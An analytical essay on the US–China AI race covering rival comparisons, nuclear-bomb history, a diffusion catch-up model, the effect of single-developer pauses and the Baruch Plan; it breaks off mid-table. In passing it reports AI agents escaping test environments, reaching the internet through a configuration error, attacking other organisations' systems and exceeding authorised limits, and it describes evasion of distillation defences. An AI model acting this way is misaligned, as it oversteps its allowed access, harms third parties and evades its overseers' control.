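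Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that no comparable attack by a Chinese company's model is publicly known. But Chinese developers have the same underlying problem. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all described agents that searched outside their test environments for answers, and DeepSeek's also brought down some of the company's internal systems. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

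The lack of reported Chinese attacks is limited evidence that none happened, because China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If each serious incident had a 20% chance of becoming public and there had been three, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. American models are also better at cyberattacks, so American companies may have met the problem first. The incidents show that the best American developers can be dangerously careless, but they don't show that Chinese developers are more careful.

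### The case for fearing a Chinese lead

The best argument for the comparison premise is that AI might make the Chinese Communist Party almost impossible to remove. Chinese voters cannot remove the Party, and no independent court or free press can restrain it. But it still needs millions of people to watch, censor and police the population, and some of them may refuse orders or do the job badly. AI could do much of this work without refusing. A decisive strategic advantage would then let the Party extend that control abroad.

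Chinese developers already build some of the Party's political demands into their products. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. When CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes how Alibaba's Qwen avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. This censorship shows that the government can make companies put its interests ahead of their users', though it is much less serious than permanent tyranny.

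Secrecy could also make accidents worse. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville adds that victims in China are a less reliable source of news about incidents. In the United States, the public first heard about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, before OpenAI published its account. If a government silences both the developer and the victim, other developers cannot learn from the accident and may repeat it.

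The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests miss. They may, and that might justify keeping them out of power stations, but it is poor evidence that the rival's version would be worse, because American models could also have faults that tests miss.

### The case against trusting an American one

Critics of the premise can cite American plans for using AI as well as American accidents. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military uses of their models. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

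That dispute supports both sides. An American company could openly refuse its government over surveillance, which would be very hard to do in China. But the government had asked for a model without those limits, and it could look for another supplier.

The leverage premise makes the problem harder, because supporters of racing want the United States to have a large lead, perhaps a decisive one. The relevant comparison is therefore between what each government would do if nobody could resist it, rather than how each behaves today, when it must consider how the other will respond. American elections and courts are real advantages, but they depend on officials and soldiers who will enforce a ruling against the president, and AI could replace many of those people in the United States too.

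Chinese officials make their own comparison. The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, fears that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system and ideology. He cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as tools that could help attackers exploit software flaws. If each government counts only threats to itself, each can sincerely believe the other's version would be worse.

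### What would show a large enough difference

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, describes asking people in Washington how large that lead should be and getting no clear answer. The premise that the rival's version would be worse also needs a number, for how much worse. Safety grades cannot supply it, because a company with three times the score is not necessarily three times as safe.

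For accidents, the most useful evidence would come from testing equally capable Chinese and American models as deployed. The two countries would also need similar rules for reporting incidents so that outsiders could compare their rates. If the main danger is loss of control, a large difference in how often the models refuse harmful requests would not be enough. One side would have to show that it had methods for keeping highly capable agents under control that the other lacked.

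Comparisons of misuse should treat open-weight and closed models separately and give governments' use of AI at least as much attention as criminals' use. The security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. We would also need to know how often hackers succeed with American models to judge whether this makes Chinese ones worse.

The political difference is already easier to see than the other two. But American limits on power might not survive a monopoly on advanced AI. Laws against using it for domestic surveillance would be some evidence that they would survive, and a court order that had stopped a government from doing so would be stronger evidence.

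Companies can also provide evidence by giving up something valuable. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release, and Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it. A company would provide more convincing evidence by stopping a profitable project that it could not make safe, even while a rival continued. But this evidence is awkward for someone who wants the company to race, because the company must be willing to lose the race to provide it.

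## How a leader's work speeds up its rival

Even if the rival's version would be worse, that is a reason to build only if our own work does not bring that version closer. The independence premise says that it does not. But a leader can help its rival in at least six ways:

- **Proof that it can be done:** the leader's success tells the rival that its effort will not be wasted.
- **Publication:** the leader's scientists describe their methods in print.
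- **Espionage:** the rival steals what the leader has kept secret.
- **Copying the product:** the rival buys, captures or uses the finished technology and learns from it.
- **Movement of staff:** people who know how to do the work go over to the rival.
- **Alarm:** the rival's government becomes frightened and pays for a programme it had neglected.

Good security can reduce espionage and some copying. It does little about proof or alarm once the rival knows that the leader has succeeded.

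### What the Soviet Union learned from the Manhattan Project

Soviet physicists were thinking about atomic bombs before the Manhattan Project existed. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had published the year before. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it. The German invasion interrupted Zeldovich and Khariton's work.

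Espionage made little difference at first. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, but did not act on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

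By then the Soviets had much better information. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had arrived at Los Alamos in 1944. He told the Soviets that plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, which could set off a simple bomb too early. This was new to them because they had no plutonium to test. He also described the American solution, implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and gave them a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions. Ted Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, also passed on information about the plutonium bomb.

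Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his scientists skip many laborious stages of the work. He could not tell most of them where the information came from, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

The Soviet bomb project got its huge budget only after Hiroshima. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the bombings proved an atomic bomb could be built. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the state's highest priority. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

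The American government itself also published useful information in the Smyth Report, its official history of the Manhattan Project, which came out days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report left out the design of the bomb but described the reactors and factories that made the material for it. The Soviets quickly produced a careful Russian translation. The American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the translation in 1948 and, as Wellerstein recounts, noticed that the translators had compared two American editions. The later edition omitted a remark that waste products from fission had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors, and the omission drew attention to the remark.

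Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work fast. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) calls the bomb they tested in August 1949 a "Sovietized" copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

The Soviets also took about 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, played a leading part in making uranium metal for the reactors. Kurchatov estimated that a hidden stock of German uranium oxide saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. This help came from Germany's programme, so the Soviets might have had it even if the Americans had never built a bomb.

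### How much time the Soviets saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was reported as saying that the spy Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. FAS mentions estimates that all the spies together saved the Soviets about two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviets could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. They tested their first in 1949, so this implies a saving of two to three years.

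A stolen design saves time only if designing the bomb would otherwise have held up the project. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with plutonium production shut down the first production reactor for a year. If Soviet scientists could have designed their own bomb while they waited for plutonium, copying the American one saved them less time than it seems. The spies still helped, though, because they also supplied information about making the bomb material.

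These estimates cover only espionage and assume that the Soviets would still have known about Hiroshima and read the Smyth Report. Removing the whole American programme would have made a larger difference, because the Soviet one might have stayed small for years. Stalin did not expect another major war for twenty or thirty years, and Holloway thinks Stalin saw the danger more in the American monopoly on the bomb than in the bomb itself. He might still have wanted a bomb eventually, but nobody can reliably date a Soviet bomb in a world without an American one.

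The independence premise was false for the Soviet Union, because American work made the Soviets faster and more determined. But when the Americans began, the rival they feared was Germany, which gained very little from their work. To check the premise properly, they would have had to ask which other countries might learn from them.

### The disputed origin of the Soviet hydrogen bomb

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme grew partly because Soviet leaders overestimated the American one. In the spring of 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets a report on American hydrogen bomb research so detailed that their leaders concluded the Americans were working hard on the weapon, although it was then a low priority in the United States. The historian Gennady Gorelik writes in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* that they responded by setting up a second team of theorists, which included Sakharov.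 Within months Sakharov had invented the layered design that the Soviets tested in 1953.

The origin of the true Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1955 is less clear. Like the American bomb, it used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Soviet physicists called this design the "Third Idea" and arrived at it in the spring of 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam.

A rival may learn from the fallout of a leader's bomb test. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that debris from the American test of November 1952 could have shown the Soviets that the fuel had been strongly compressed. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews that the proportions of different isotopes would have revealed this. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build their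 own bomb. Britain apparently learned the principle from Soviet debris supplied by the Americans. According to De Geer (1991), many people have suggested that the Soviets learned it from American debris in the same way.

But a secret Soviet report makes this less likely. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) analysed fallout from the American tests of 1954 and was described in its own text as the first systematic study of the American bombs. If that is right, the Soviets had not thoroughly studied the 1952 debris before they had the Third Idea. Another laboratory could have done so without the report mentioning it, though Kurchatov was well placed to know of such work.

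Gorelik sets out three other explanations:

- The Soviet weapons scientist German Goncharov thought that Fuchs's 1948 report, which had mentioned compression by radiation, became useful again in 1954.
- The American weapons designer Thomas Reed suspected a second spy.
- Gorelik himself thinks that Sakharov worked out the idea and that Zeldovich then recognised it from the Fuchs report, which Sakharov had never seen.

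No document proves any of these. One Soviet participant, Lev Feoktistov, thought the idea had come too suddenly to be entirely home-grown.

Wellerstein and Geist make the best case for independent invention. A Soviet memo from January 1954 shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like Sakharov's layered device at the other, so the new design could have grown out of the old one. Even after developing it, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle, which would be strange if they had copied the American design. The Soviet security services also never claimed credit, though doing so would have discredited Sakharov after he became a dissident.

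On this evidence, the Soviets probably did not need American secrets to find the design, though the American explosions may have encouraged them to look for it. This somewhat weakens York's case for waiting, since he thought the Soviets would most probably have taken until 1957 or 1958 without an American test. The evidence also shows how quickly a follower can become less dependent, because the laboratory that copied an American bomb in 1949 was designing its own a few years later.

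### From o1-preview to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

DeepSeek could hardly have developed R1 from scratch in the four months after o1-preview came out. Either it was already working on something similar, or o1-preview helped it a great deal. At the least, OpenAI had shown DeepSeek that the approach worked before DeepSeek finished R1.

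The main evidence for independent invention is DeepSeek's published method. DeepSeek reported that it rewarded a model for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that one version learned to reason at length without first seeing worked examples. OpenAI had kept its own training method secret and hidden o1-preview's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied either. Even so, DeepSeek might have pursued the idea more slowly, or with less computing power, if OpenAI had not gone first.

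### How much Chinese companies learn from American models

Distillation lets a company learn from a rival's model by training its own model on the answers. The most detailed official accusation against Chinese companies came on 8 September, when three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*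 (2026), they also spread requests across pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. One company, MiniMax, tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which is a much stronger claim than that they use it. Parts of the advisory do not support it well:

- It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 was built. At least eight of them came out after R1. They could have helped with later updates, but not with the original release. The list also omits o1-preview, the model that R1 most resembled.
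- DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens. Even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. A small number of good examples can matter a lot late in training, but the volume alone does not make distillation the core of the work.
- It says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so the data could have affected only the last stage of training.

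The agencies are more convincing when they say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. If DeepSeek relied on answers from American models, American companies paid for part of its research.

American developers have made accusations of their own. The Korea Times reports that in September Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude. Beijing called the American claims unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Many do, but that is consistent with Chinese companies using it too. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, said the accusations are still contested.

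In the autumn of 2026 distillation became harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and American developers were hiding more of their models' reasoning. The agencies had also advised developers to vary the answers they gave suspected distillers, or secretly switch those users to weaker models. In November Tom's Hardware cited a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with the hidden reasoning. But the rules on renting chips were tightened at about the same time, so such reports cannot show how much of any slowdown came from the limits on distillation. Comparing companies that still had plenty of chips with those that did not would be more informative. If both groups fell behind, mainly in the skills they had been distilling, that would point to the limits on distillation.

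Chinese companies also do work that no American model could do for them. DeepSeek, for example, is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Like the Soviet bomb project, a company can copy some abilities and still have strong engineers.

The accusation creates a problem for Americans who also use the rival argument. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, China would not build the same technology "anyway", or at least not nearly as soon. A supporter can reasonably answer that the United States should build advanced AI and protect it better, but this requires companies to restrict the same outputs they sell to customers around the world.

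### A model of catching up

The economic model Gan used to estimate the value of a pause also shows how much difference diffusion could make. The follower trails the leader by a capability gap G. It progresses through its own research at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap each month, so its total speed is a + δG.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The catch-up time follows in four steps:

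1. The gap now shrinks at a rate of a + δG. After t months it is (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.
2. Let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The gap reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + u, so the catch-up time is **ln(1 + u)/δ**.
3. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were moving at a + δG₀. The leader therefore took G₀/(a + δG₀) months to cross the gap, and this is the calendar lag.
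4. Dividing the catch-up time by the calendar lag gives **(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u**.

When there is no diffusion, u is zero and the follower's catch-up time equals its calendar lag. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch up compared with that lag, because once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as it gets closer.

With u = 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59/3.9, or about 2. A follower with a calendar lag of six months would need about 12 months to catch up. Diffusion supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of its progress. Its own research moves at a fifth of the leader's speed, so without diffusion it would need about 29 months to cross the same gap.

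Gan also calculates u for calendar lags of four and eight months, keeping the catch-up time at 12 months:

| Calendar lag | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Time to cross the gap without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

A short calendar lag therefore does not show that the rival would arrive soon on its own. Suppose, in the six-month case, that the leader would reach a certain level of capability in month 12. If the leader continues, the follower gets there in month 18. If the leader stops today, the follower needs 12 months to draw level and another 59 to go further by itself, so it arrives in about month 71. In this example, the leader's stopping delays that level of AI by almost five years, rather than the six months one would expect from the lag alone.

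That figure is too high if the follower's own research speeds up over time, as it does in Gan's full model. In one simulation with that model, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

A leader that slows down can also slow its follower. In the simple version with u = 3.9, a leader that dropped to half speed would keep its lead, because half speed is still faster than the follower's own research. The follower would have less to learn from and would eventually slow to half speed too. The leader's margin would shrink, however, with the catch-up time falling from 12 months to about seven.

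The claim that Chinese AI depends on American work for 80% of its progress is unproven, because the inputs come from a scenario rather than data. The AI Futures Project proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, and Gan calculated how much diffusion those numbers would require. If the true catch-up time were equal to the lag, the same formula would give no diffusion. Gan's paper is also a single-author preprint.

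The result also depends on the assumption that diffusion fades as the gap closes. If diffusion continued at a constant speed until the follower caught up, the catch-up time would equal the calendar lag, no matter how large the share from diffusion. In the full model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader.

The tighter defences of 2026 could provide some evidence for or against this model. If diffusion supplies 80% of a follower's progress and the leader stops all of it, the calendar lag should grow by about 0.8 months every month, from six months to nearly 11 after half a year. If the lag stays near six months, either the follower depends less on the leader than the model implies or the defences are not stopping much diffusion.

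## How much one AI developer changes the timing

The catch-up model in the last section has a single leader. In reality several American companies develop frontier models within weeks or months of one another, so if one of them withdrew, the next to reach a given capability would probably be another American company. The change in the arrival date has three parts:

- **Replacement time:** how much later the next developer would have reached the same level anyway.
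- **Lost example and competition:** the remaining developers have one fewer rival to learn from and to fear, which slows them down.
- **Released resources:** they can hire the company's staff, buy its chips and serve its customers, which speeds them up.

Suppose the leading company is 24 months from some capability and the next is 26 months away. If the leader withdraws, the other two parts change the second company's speed for the whole 26 months:

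| Slower without the leader's example | Faster with its resources | Second company arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Month 26 | 2 months |
| 10% | 8% | Month 26.7 | 2.7 months |
| 20% | 5% | Month 31 | 7 months |
| 5% | 15% | Month 23.8 | None; it arrives slightly sooner |

Nobody has measured those two percentages, and most of the disagreement about one company's effect is about how large they are. If the company that withdraws was not going to be first, its replacement time is zero and only the percentages matter.

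### Estimates for single projects and products

The simplest way to estimate one project's effect on timing is to divide its effort by the whole field's. A team of 20 in a field of 20,000 supplies 0.1% of a year's work, which the whole field does in about nine hours. One forum writer estimated a project's effect from a similar average but later conceded that the estimate was uninformative, because work at the frontier probably counts for much more than other work.

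Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) guessed that his work between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He thought others would have developed the method anyway as it became more useful. He also expected developers to make up some of any delay later, because those who start scaling up from a lower level of spending can do so faster.

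OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, and commenters on Christiano's post argued about that product. One estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The commenter started from a critic's guess that ChatGPT had led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, out of a total of $200–500 billion in 2023, which is an increase of 2–5%. The commenter thought an increase of that size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, 5% more in one year would save 2.6 weeks, so in estimating less than a week, the commenter assumed that extra money has diminishing returns.

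The critic preferred an estimate of 8–16 weeks, expecting much of the extra money to go directly to AGI research, where it would count for three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense. The critic worried most about new competitors, since Google and Microsoft were now both investing heavily.

Another reply in the discussion was that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only made people pay attention 15 weeks earlier, a delay of 8–16 weeks to AGI looks too long, because much of the research was already under way. The larger estimate is more plausible if the release permanently changed who was competing.

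Some contributions may be harder to replace than a product release. Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training, the method behind the GPT models, at OpenAI. One forum commenter doubted that anyone else would have done the same a month later, because breakthroughs at these companies often came from small teams whose approach was unpopular until it worked. Another participant in the RLHF discussion considered generative pre-training a natural next step once Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the kind of neural network the GPT models use.

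### Why the effects do not add up

One forum commenter gives a much larger estimate, arguing that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, that alone would probably delay AGI by five to ten years. The commenter thinks other developers are mostly following these three or pursuing dead ends, and cites OpenAI's o1, whose success persuaded other companies to invest heavily in reasoning models.

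Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average on Epoch AI's index, but a short lag doesn't rule out a long delay. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind arrived almost five years late when diffusion supplied 80% of its progress. The estimate of five to ten years therefore requires very heavy diffusion, or some other reason the remaining developers would slow down sharply.

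One company's withdrawal may delay a capability by only a few weeks even if several companies withdrawing together would delay it by years. Suppose company A would reach a capability in 24 months, company B in 25, and the next developer in 60. The delay is one month if only A withdraws, zero if only B does, and 36 months if both do. A and B can each truthfully say that stopping alone would make almost no difference, although their work together brings the capability forward by three years.

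The individual effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. Suppose A has a method and B has the only suitable chips, and neither can succeed without the other before month 60. If either or both withdraw from a joint project due in month 24, the delay is 36 months. Adding the two individual delays gives 72 months, twice the delay when both withdraw.

The same issue came up in the argument about ChatGPT, where one participant objected that if a single product could explain $10 billion of investment, the many other influences on AI spending would add up to far more than the actual variation. Later, the commenter who had given the estimate of one to four weeks conceded that independent influences do not add up this way. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, typically produce a total variation of only $100 billion, because some cancel others out. ChatGPT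 could therefore have had a $10 billion effect, though this does not show that it did.

### How long a lead lasts

The best available data on how soon another model overtakes the leader come from Epoch AI's index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median model had held it for about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

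Seven weeks is a rough guide to replacement time, for several reasons:

- Lee's figure is for models. A company that replaces its own best model keeps the lead for longer than either model does.
- The next developer may have had an equally good model before it released one. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, developers release models every two to six weeks and hold back stronger ones for internal research.
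- Small differences decide who leads. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, the whole frontier rises by less than two points in seven weeks.
- The index itself changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks in July, seven of which feed into it.

Even with better measurement, the data could not show how quickly each new leader would have reached the same level alone, because each had been competing with the previous leader and could learn from its example. The data also could not show how much faster a rival would progress with the leader's former staff and chips.

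### What the pauses of 2026 show

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense if a company without a lead cannot delay the technology by stopping. According to a report described by Fudan University, a laboratory pausing alone would also fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Falling behind would hurt the laboratory, but that does not show how much its pause would delay the technology.

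Later in the year both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work:

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
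| October | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November onwards | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses are weak evidence that competitors slow down together. In August the columnist M.G. Siegler compared the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, though there was no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic had both just discovered that their own models had attacked other organisations, so each had a reason to pause whatever the other did.

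OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During those 11 days Anthropic released two models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The first came out two days after the pause began, too soon to be a response. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists more product launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early October and says they did not look like a pause. Launches are poor evidence either way, because companies finish most of the work on a model well before they release it. It would be more useful to know when rivals started new training runs or how many chips they used.

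The pause was also too short to have a measurable effect. The frontier normally rises by about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index in 11 days, and a single new release can move it by more than that.

OpenAI withheld a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is still a limited test of how much one developer changes the timing, because shelving a release does not stop research, and OpenAI could apply what it had learned to the next model.

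Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best evidence that rivals keep going when one developer waits. In October Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*). If he is right, competitors kept advancing while Anthropic waited. But Amodei has an interest in stressing the sacrifice, and the episode does not show whether competitors moved faster or slower than they would have if Anthropic had not held Mythos back.

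The longest halt to training is still under way. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but the same closeness limits how much the pause can delay the technology. If rivals' speed doesn't change, a pause delays the first arrival by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. A company that leads by four weeks and pauses for six delays the technology by four, and one that is not in the lead doesn't delay it at all.

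Anthropic's delay frees few resources for competitors. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up some of the lost time. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, but these limits concern later systems and would not slow current training.

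Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining would have started or when it does start. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October investor filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The delay is probably real, but outsiders will find it hard to measure its effect on anyone else.

So far, good evidence shows that rivals kept releasing models during the pauses, but none shows that one company's pause made another speed up or slow down.

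### If the effect is only a few weeks

If a company's withdrawal would delay AI by only a few weeks, neither abstaining nor taking part achieves much, at least through timing. The company therefore cannot consistently claim both that AI would arrive at almost the same time without it and that its work is bringing medical cures years closer.

A few weeks may still matter. At Gan's illustrative rate of learning, four extra weeks of safety research lower the hazard by nearly 8%. That would reduce a 10% chance of catastrophe to about 9.3% if the next developer used the results. For a danger this large, a reduction of 0.7 percentage points is a substantial benefit of abstaining, and a company that brings the date forward by four weeks has to count the same amount as a harm. One participant in the RLHF discussion said more generally that "doing things sooner matters a lot", even if someone else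 would have done them later.

To justify taking part, a company therefore needs a benefit that outweighs the acceleration it causes. Christiano defended his own research this way. He accepted that it had brought powerful AI a few days closer, but argued that researchers needed to try simple safety methods before they could work on harder problems. Whether he was right depends on what researchers learned from trying those methods.

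Anthropic relies more on influence. It describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and gives competitors reasons to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Amodei, for example, asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is also some public evidence of influence. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

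But thezvi points out that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's presence encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Influence could therefore justify being near the frontier without justifying trying to push it forward.

Stopping might also influence people. The short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines the company halting at a cost of $150–250 billion, which leaves investors asking what it knows and whether others will stop. A sacrifice that large would be a more convincing warning than an essay. The real six-week delay was a much weaker signal. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

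The safety argument for taking part in AI development is that a less careful company would otherwise have the same customers and the same place at the frontier. This argument is strongest if the careful company replaces the less careful one. If both go ahead, the less careful company releases its model a few weeks after the careful one, with most of the dangers still present. The careful company would have to use its lead to change what the other does, and the median lead is about seven weeks.

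## What a lead buys: the American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its lead was about thirty times as long as the seven-week median lead among AI models. If the leverage premise is right that being first gives a country some influence over what its rival does later, the effect should be easy to see in those four years. American leaders tried to use the monopoly to get an agreement, and then to apply diplomatic pressure. A few people also wanted to use it to destroy the Soviet programme.

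### The offer to give up the bomb

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a series of American plans for putting atomic energy under international control. The most detailed was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which a State Department committee under Dean Acheson produced with consultants including Oppenheimer.

The consultants thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because peaceful and military programmes need much of the same material and equipment. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a country would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. According to OSTI's *international control*,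 a US Department of Energy history, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized an international plant on its soil might build a bomb in only 12 months, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

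Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous plants | UN authority | UN authority, with a larger role for private companies in mining | No international owner |
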